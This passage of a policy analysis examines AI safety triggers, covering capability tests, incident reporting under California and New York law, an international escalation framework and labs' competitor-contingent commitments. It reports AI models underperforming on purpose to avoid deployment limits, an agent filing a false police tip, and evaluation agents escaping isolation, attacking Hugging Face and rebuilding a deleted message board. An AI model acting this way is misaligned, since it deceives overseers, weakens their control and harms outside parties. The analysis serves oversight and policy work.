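If testing continues, many of these misses become delays, which last less than two months in the example with 120 tests. More attempts per test would also help. Four times as many would halve the random error, and the chance of missing this model would fall below 1% even with 1,200 tries. But extra attempts would not help if the testers' method can't draw out the capability, and if every lab uses that method, ten clean results can all be wrong for the same reason.

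### Safeguards unless testers rule out the capability

A trigger can also reverse the burden of proof, so that safeguards apply unless testers rule out a dangerous capability. Doubt then leads to extra safeguards instead of a missed dangerous capability, but some harmless models will fail the test. If each harmless model passes 90% of the time and the results are independent, ten will all pass only 35% of the time. An "any" trigger with a collective response would therefore fire 65% of the time even if all ten models were harmless.

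Larger tests reduce this problem. In every row of the table, a harmless model again succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and a model with a 1% success rate has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Attempts per model | Successes allowed | One harmless model passes | Ten harmless models all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 42% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 77% |
| 913 | 4 | 99.8% | 98% |

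Anthropic applied a reversed burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. A model reached that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

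Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold that it did not need the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards but "could not rule out the need" for them, though it did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. According to the report, determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so a rule that required a firm answer first would have left Opus 4 with weaker protection in the meantime.

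A false alarm would have had fairly minor consequences. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons, which required a moderate amount of extra computing. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards before they became necessary, and could remove them if later tests showed the model didn't need them. They applied to Anthropic's own model and did not require any other lab to stop work.

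OpenAI reached a similar decision about cyber attacks in February 2026. In November 2025, it had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below its "High" threshold for cyber capability but expected models to cross it soon. A model meets this threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached this level, but OpenAI could not rule it out and so treated the model as High.

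OpenAI based this on three sets of tests: hacking challenges, vulnerabilities in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios, though a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks. The evidence therefore did not confirm that the model had crossed the High threshold.

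Anthropic and OpenAI reversed the burden of proof at different points. Anthropic's rule applied until the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold, whereas OpenAI applied the safeguards only after a model had passed three tests. Requiring all three makes misses more likely. If a truly High model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would fail at least one 27% of the time. OpenAI had judged the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High because its operations were not consistent enough.

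Deliberate underperformance could cause the same kind of miss. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, but this does not correct for deliberately wrong answers.

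A collective trigger would need to specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as crossing the threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which is more definite than the company's document. If admitting doubt could stop work at every lab, a company that wanted to take precautions with its own model would have a reason to keep quiet.

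When the burden of proof stays on those who think a model has crossed a threshold, doubt about whether it has can fail to trigger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, the company was less confident in August 2026 than before that the threshold had not been met, and METR's review reinforced that doubt. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, the doubt would have been enough to require the safeguards.

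### When nobody tests the first lab to cross

None of these methods helps with a lab that nobody tests. Suppose testers examine only seven of the ten labs in the example, where each lab has a 10% chance of having crossed, and all seven get clean results. The chance that at least one of the ten has crossed is then 38%, compared with 20% if all ten had been tested and cleared. Even perfect tests of the seven would leave a 27% chance, all from the three untested labs.

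The gap in testing can also delay the trigger. If the ten labs' crossing dates are independent and have a six-month standard deviation, there is a 30% chance that one of the three untested labs crosses first. A trigger that covers only the other seven fires about 1.1 months late on average. There is no delay 70% of the time, but when there is one, it averages almost four months. If the untested lab is far ahead, as in the earlier example with one leader and nine followers, the delay is about 15 months.

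These figures assume that testers leave out labs at random, which is unlikely. Leaving out labs far behind the frontier does little harm, since they would rarely be the first to cross the threshold. But a lab that expects to fail has the strongest reason to refuse a test, and a secret project may not appear on anyone's list. AISI's April comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI could show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but clean results from both could not have ruled out a crossing at another lab.

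Labs that have had models tested also have models that testers haven't examined. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, and by then time horizons at the frontier had probably doubled again. A claim that no lab has crossed the threshold should therefore list the models tested and the date of each test.

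## Triggers that count incidents across many deployments

Some triggers fire when a deployed AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it, so any use of any system they cover can set them off. Testers may try a model a few thousand times before its release, but afterwards people can send it billions of requests a day. With that many uses, a trigger that fires on any incident is almost certain to fire soon, even if each use is extremely safe.

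### One failure in a billion uses

Suppose a model fails harmfully in one use out of a billion, people use it a billion times a day, and the failures are independent. The formula for an "any" trigger then gives the chance of at least one failure in a day:

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Over a week the chance is 99.9%. If use doubles, the daily chance rises to 86%.

Making the model safer mostly postpones the trigger. If the failure rate is a hundred times lower, the chance that the trigger fires falls to 1% a day but is still 97% over a year. The chances are the same if the failure rate stays at one in a billion but people notice only one failure in a hundred. A company can therefore delay such a trigger by improving its model or by looking less carefully for failures.

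Failures may also come in batches, for instance when a faulty update affects many users at once. If they come ten at a time and the average number stays the same, the daily chance of an incident drops to about 10%, but the chance over 30 days is still 95%.

### Count, rate and severity

An incident rule can depend on the number of incidents, the rate per use or the severity of the worst one, and these can move in different directions. Suppose use of a model grows tenfold while its developer makes each use five times safer. The count doubles from one incident a day to two, but the rate falls by 80%. The public suffers twice as many failures even though the model is much safer, so a trigger based on the count would come closer to firing while one based on the rate would move further from it.

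The more incidents there are, the more severe the worst one tends to be. If one incident in a thousand is serious, an increase from one incident a day to two raises the chance of a serious incident within a year from 31% to 52%.

As the number of incidents grows, the size of the worst one grows at a rate that depends on how the harms vary in size. If they follow an exponential distribution, the largest of 365 incidents averages about 6.5 times the size of an average one, and doubling the number of incidents raises that only to 7.2. But if the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, doubling the number of incidents doubles the typical size of the worst. Adding up past incidents therefore gives a fair picture of the danger under the exponential distribution, but under the other, a long record of small incidents is little help in predicting the next large one.

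A rate trigger can be set above the number of incidents that everyone expects. If incidents average one a day, a rule that fires at 45 or more in a 30-day period would give a false alarm in about 0.6% of periods, or 7% of years, and would detect a doubling of the rate 98% of the time. A rate trigger needs a reliable baseline and a record of how much people use the system. It also needs time for incidents to accumulate, so it is a poor choice for a failure that could kill many people the first time it happens.

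### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion attempts without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk from a much smaller sample.

The method uses the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 for that request. A test that takes one answer per query would probably record only a refusal. Measuring the probability shows testers how close the model came to failing.

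Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast several kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, so it measures the most effective query that anyone sends. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour if the model answers each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces a harmful answer, calculated with the "any" formula using a separate probability for each query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the aggregate risk is 63%, although the worst-query risk is 0.001%. A developer who looked only for a reliable attack would miss this danger. Another measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

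To forecast these risks, the method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For each of the ten highest scores in the evaluation, it finds the share of queries that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of that share, and extends the line to rarer queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in very large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of those values approaches one of three families. The method assumes that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is nearly straight at the extreme. The forecast would eventually be too high if the scores belonged to the family with a fixed upper limit, and would be too low if they belonged to the one with the heaviest tail.

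Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, so that the ten highest scores cover the range from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. Suppose also that the elicitation probability is 10^−6 at the top 1% and 10^−4 at the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third while the queries have become ten times rarer, and the straight line implies that it will keep shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten.

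| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

No query the developer saw had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, but the developer should expect one in 100,000 queries to cause a failure about one time in 60.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each question. For most experiments they calculated the probability that the tested model would give a specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They used a small set of queries as the evaluation and a separate, larger set as the deployment, so they could compare each forecast with the true result. They tested Claude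 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of evaluation and deployment sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

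Some forecasts missed by far more than the average. If the 72% figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Forecasts of aggregate risk that used 1,000 queries to predict deployments of up to 500,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half that of the simpler method. A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so the team also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases in that smaller experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

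The team also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. When no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

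Forecasting a real deployment would be harder. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. Each line is fitted to only ten scores, so one unusual query can change its slope, and a small evaluation may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to a model's defences and users find new purposes for it. In a separate experiment on automated attacks, the forecasts were somewhat too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. Someone using them to predict when an "any incident" trigger will fire might therefore expect it too early.

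The method may be more useful as a warning during deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries to measure how close a model is to producing a given behaviour. A trigger based on that measure could fire before the first harmful answer, and the developer could update the forecast as use changed.

### Incident reporting in California and New York

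Existing laws define incidents narrowly so that not every failure triggers them. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The term includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and unauthorised access to or modification of them, if the result is death or bodily injury. It also includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

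Another category is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a crime such as murder or theft.

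Only one category doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, but the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives different deadlines.

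| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to believe so reasonably |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

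New York legislators added the "reasonable belief" wording late, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The governor's proposal, like California's law, required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. The broader wording will produce more false reports and fewer missed incidents, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the only response is a report. Developers in both states can amend their reports later, and both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests.

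The laws require serious harm, so ordinary errors don't set them off, but a single qualifying incident in any deployment still can. If a billion daily uses each carry a one-in-a-trillion chance of a reportable injury, the chance of at least one such injury in a year is 31%.

The harm requirement also creates a gap, because a developer can discover that someone has stolen its model without ever learning whether the thief hurt anyone. A broader definition in SB 53 includes theft of weights that results only in property damage, but it applies to the law's whistleblower protections and not to the reporting duty.

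### When an incident calls for an international response

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that would close part of this gap. It applies eight criteria in sequence and ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for international mobilisation, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

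The assessor first checks that AI helped cause the incident and that the case is in scope. Three conditions then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly assist misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
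- the developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or network of AI agents.

Gomez and colleagues justify these exceptions by arguing that there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. As a precedent, they cite the international health rules that require countries to report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, however mild the outbreak looks.

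If none of the three conditions applies, the assessor looks for related incidents. Incidents count as one cluster if they share a cause and fall within a set period. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar pattern of deployment and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The assessor then rates the cluster's combined harm. This catches harms that look minor individually, but it also makes the result depend on the amount of use. If incidents with the same cause happen once a month on average, a new one has a 63% chance of following another within 30 days and a 95% chance within 90. As use grows, almost every incident will belong to a cluster, and the combined harm will grow too.

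The severity scale has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An incident escalates if the harm in any category, such as physical injury or financial loss, is severe or catastrophic. A less harmful incident can escalate if it causes harm in more than one country, requires action abroad to contain, or does irreversible damage with consequences beyond one country's borders.

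Near misses, events in which people narrowly avoided harm, come last. A near miss leads to an alert if the harm would have been severe or catastrophic and the same weakness could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise the framework discards it. The response to a near miss is therefore weaker than the response to actual harm, unless one of the three immediate conditions applies.

In a trial on ten real or alleged incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The framework worked best on distinct events with a clear cause and had trouble with ongoing harms. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. A product used worldwide would always meet the cross-border criterion, so applying the framework would mean either escalating permanently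 or ignoring the problem.

Gomez and colleagues recommend borrowing from banking, where regulators expect some fraud and act when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado likewise call for acceptable baselines and a defined rate or size of change that would lead to escalation. For continuing harms, both proposals in effect replace a trigger that any incident can set off with one based on a rate.

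The trial also shows how much the severity rating depends on the assessor. In one of the ten cases, xAI's Grok model had generated very large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children. The paper attributes the escalation to the combined severity of the images in one passage, but concludes in another that no category of harm reached the severe level and that the case escalated because the harm crossed borders. Both explanations lead to escalation here, but a similar case confined to one country might escalate only under the first.

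### A false tip and a break-in

Two incidents from July 2026, three months after Gomez and colleagues published their framework, are a harder test of these rules. In one, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covered the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident along with other unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

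In the other, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

| Rule | False police tip | Hugging Face break-in |
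|---|---|---|
| "Any incident" | Fires | Fires |
| California's SB 53 | Does not fire | Might fire, as deception of the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Does not fire | More likely to fire, on a reasonable belief |
| Framework of Gomez and colleagues | Discard or alert | Alert or escalate |

Neither state law covers the tip, because it injured nobody, was far from catastrophic and misled the police rather than Anthropic. It may also have come from a model below the laws' compute threshold, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models.

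Because other companies also give agents access to the internet, the false tip in the murder case qualifies for an alert under the international framework if an assessor thinks it could have done someone serious and lasting harm had the police believed it. Otherwise, the framework excludes it. In the closest case in the trial, an agent publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and this led to an alert.

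An alert would have been the right response to the tip. Other developers could have checked their own agents for the same fault, without anyone having to stop work over a message that ended up as spam. A shorter reporting deadline might not have helped much, because the deadline in both state laws runs only from when the developer learns of an incident. Any part of the two months that passed before Anthropic noticed the tip would not have counted.

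The break-in is harder to classify. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but there is no sign that this attack injured anybody or did $1 billion in damage. The break-in could still qualify as deception of the developer. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI deleted it, which looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls. The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because this evaluation tested hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. A regulator would still have to show that the conduct was deceptive and that it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York's standard would make an early report more likely, because OpenAI would need only a reasonable belief that both were true.

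Under the international framework, whether the break-in meets the immediate trigger depends on how loss of control is defined. The trigger applies when the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene, which would require evidence that OpenAI could not reliably stop the agents. But the paper's summary describes the same trigger as an AI system that has "evaded the control of its frontier developer", and agents that escaped their isolation and attacked another company easily fit that description. Even under the stricter wording, the break-in could lead to an alert as a near miss.

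Any sensible rule would have required a report of the break-in to the authorities within days, because it affected an outside company, hundreds of agents took part, and the same weakness could exist at other labs. If SB 53 did not require a report, its requirement of death or injury excluded a serious warning sign.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, seeking a court order for changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The suit doesn't determine whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as a case under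 the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A rule that stopped work after any loss of control would have fired at the first incident, whether or not it was dangerous. SB 53's category for loss of control would have covered only incidents that killed or injured someone. A trigger based on the rate of incidents would require data on how many tests OpenAI had run and when the incidents happened. According to Smalley, California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. With only the total, a regulator can't tell whether the agents were becoming harder to control or OpenAI was running more of them.

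## Company commitments that depend on what rivals do

Every trigger described so far makes a rule stricter when it fires, so that a lab pauses, adds safeguards or sends a report. An "any" trigger can also make a rule looser. A company may promise strict safeguards for its most dangerous models but reserve the right to relax them if any competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do this, or seem to.

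Competitor-contingent commitments are promises whose force depends on what rival developers have done or will do. Most rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline might be a world without the model, the models of 2023 or the company's own previous release. Such comparisons are often sensible because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate, but using a competitor's model as the baseline is disputed.

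*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for GovAI, examines the practice of judging an AI system's risk against that of competitors' systems. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to this practice explicitly or implicitly. It is unusual in other industries. An airline, for example, would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. A principle in European transport regulation instead requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

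### What the clauses allowed

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and that actor's conduct posed a serious risk to the world. A single actor anywhere could meet this condition. Anthropic's reason was that its own models would then add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

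The original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception. It applied in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments. The company widened the exception in October 2024.

OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025 and was still current that October, applies if "another frontier AI model developer" develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then adjust its own safeguards, but under stricter conditions than Anthropic's. It would have to confirm the situation rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information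 to support this.

Google DeepMind's wording of September 2025 is closer to an "all" rule. The company argues that some safeguards reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This gives a reason the company might hold back, but doesn't commit it to doing so. The company is more definite about security against theft, saying it may lower its recommended level if a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security. The February 2025 version said that Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company removed that line in September.

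Meta's threshold itself includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches Meta's critical level only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from two companies could both stay below the level, because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

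### Finding a careless rival by mistake

Suppose a company has six rivals, all with adequate safeguards, and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each one to be lax. The chance that it wrongly finds at least one lax rival is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. A clause that releases the company from its own safeguards if it judges any rival lax would therefore wrongly release it almost half the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the error rate for each rival would have to be under 0.9%.

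OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation could bring the rate down that far, or nearly. If two independent checks each had a 10% error rate and both had to find a rival lax, the chance of a mistake would fall to 1% for each rival and about 6% for at least one of the six. But both checks may rely on the same public documents, in which case they would often make the same mistake.

Williams and colleagues divide the assessment into three steps. The company has to determine that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

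A model's capabilities are hard to judge even with full access, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 showed. Outsiders have to rely on model cards and press releases, which may exaggerate performance or describe tests that nobody can compare.

A competitor's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret and a model's behaviour does not reveal them all. Different techniques can also give equal protection. Companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge a competitor's any better.

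A company can err in either direction at either step, but only overestimating the rival's capability or underestimating its protection can wrongly release the company from its commitment. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to make those errors. None of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues studied explained how the company would carry out the three steps.

### When one more weakly guarded model adds no risk

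Sometimes the finding that a rival is lax will be correct. If each of six rivals has an independent 20% chance of being lax, there is a 74% chance that at least one is. Whether relaxing in response is harmless depends on the kind of risk.

For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the competitor's weakly guarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two such models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

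An example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose dangerous requests succeed 50% of the time on one careless company's model and 5% of the time on five other companies' models. If the five then relax their safeguards until 40% succeed, they would still be more protective than the careless company, as OpenAI's clause would require.

| What attackers do | Success before the five relax | Success afterwards |
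|---|---|---|
| All use the weakest model | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly over the six models | 12.5% | 42% |
| Each try all six models, which fail independently | 61% | 96% |

Only the top row supports the argument that the change is harmless. The bottom row uses the "any" formula again, because an attacker needs only one model to fail. Real models fail on many of the same requests, so the true increase would be smaller than the formula gives.

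Accidents are a clearer case. If a badly guarded chatbot gives harmful medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, the harm grows with the number of people who use such chatbots, whichever company runs them. The risk of losing control of AI also grows with the number of weakly guarded models. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two nearly double the risk, and six independent ones raise it to about 6%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would raise the total risk further.

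The law may not favour the companies either. Williams and colleagues compare this situation to that of five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working there, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each one liable. A company that recognised a danger before weakening its safeguards would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

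### How one defector can lower everyone's safeguards

A rule that compares each company with its laxest rival lets the least responsible company set the standard. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could lead many others to relax at about the same time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall, because no company following such a rule can become less protective than the original defector. But every company could still end up only slightly more protective than the defector.

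A company may relax its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival has done so. Suppose seven companies all have good safeguards, and each has a clause that lets it relax them if any rival is lax. Each company assesses six others, which makes 42 judgements. If each judgement has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 42 are correct is about 1%. If the companies all rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, there is in effect one judgement about each company, and the chance that all seven are correct is 48%. The chance that at least one company is mistakenly permitted to relax is therefore between 52% and 99%. If that company does relax, the other six can cite a real lax rival. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the member of a group with the most favourable view of an action takes it on everyone's behalf.

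Anthropic's "might" and OpenAI's "could" allow the companies to relax their commitments in response to rivals but don't require them to. Public notice of a change also helps, since a rival that has been misjudged can correct the record. Notice some weeks before the change would help more, but OpenAI's clause doesn't require it.

Standards can also decline without any company defecting. In what Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" effect, each company accepts an increase in risk too small to look serious, and nobody tracks the total. If six companies each make a change that raises the total risk by 5%, it ends up 34% higher after one round and 80% higher after two.

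### Anthropic reverses the default

Anthropic dropped its clause on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. In earlier versions, it had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It now promises a modest set of measures whatever its rivals do, and recommends more demanding ones for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model.

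According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters mainly when the evidence is unclear, because with perfect information "no rival is lax" and "all rivals are safe" would mean the same thing. Suppose that for each of six rivals there is a 10% chance of clear evidence that it is lax. The table compares a rule that keeps strong safeguards unless a rival is clearly lax with one that requires them only if every rival is clearly safe.

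| Chance that the evidence about a rival is unclear | Strong safeguards required unless any rival is clearly lax | Strong safeguards required only if all rivals are clearly safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 53% |
| 10% | 53% | 26% |
| 30% | 53% | 5% |
| 50% | 53% | 0.4% |

Outsiders know little about most developers' safeguards, so the lower rows are more realistic. Under the old rule, rivals got the benefit of the doubt, so Anthropic had to keep its own safeguards up when it was unsure about theirs. Under the new rule, Anthropic can decide whether to keep them up in that case.

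### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. Its Appendix A sets out three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates an obligation.

| Scenario | What must be true of competitors | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
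| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay lasts only while it believes the lead is significant, so one close competitor can end the duty. If each of six rivals has an independent 10% chance of being close, all six are far behind only 53% of the time. The duty also requires clear evidence that they are far behind. If Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of getting that evidence for each distant rival, the duty applies 28% of the time.

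This scenario may soon matter because Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner reports that, on the same day, the company removed from its share-sale documents a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", but the policy does not explain how a finding about the company's overall rate of progress applies to a particular model. If Anthropic will "imminently develop" a highly capable model, its duty depends on whether a competitor will soon do the same.

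It is difficult to tell from outside whether a rival is close to the threshold. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR could not settle whether the company's July models had crossed it, and Anthropic has no comparable access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have clear evidence that neither is close, and without that evidence it has no duty to delay under this scenario.

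The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures has the opposite weakness, because it requires every competitor to have them and Anthropic to recognise that they do. If all six rivals are safe and Anthropic has a 90% chance of recognising this for each one, it recognises all six only 53% of the time. If each rival also has only an 80% chance of being safe, the duty applies 14% of the time. Only rivals at or near the threshold count, so the duty is more likely to apply early on, when there are fewer of them. With two such rivals, the same assumptions give 52%. As more companies catch up, the duty becomes less likely to apply, and one newcomer without strong safety measures is enough to release Anthropic from having to match the rivals that have them.

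General upleveling is an "any" trigger that raises standards. If each of six rivals has a 10% chance of developing a better and affordable safeguard, there is a 47% chance that at least one does, and each additional rival raises that chance. GovAI welcomed the commitment as support for a "race to the top" and encouraged other companies to copy it. But the response it requires is the weakest of the three, because the company only has to make an effort. Appendix A requires a delay only under conditions that a single rival can prevent from being met.

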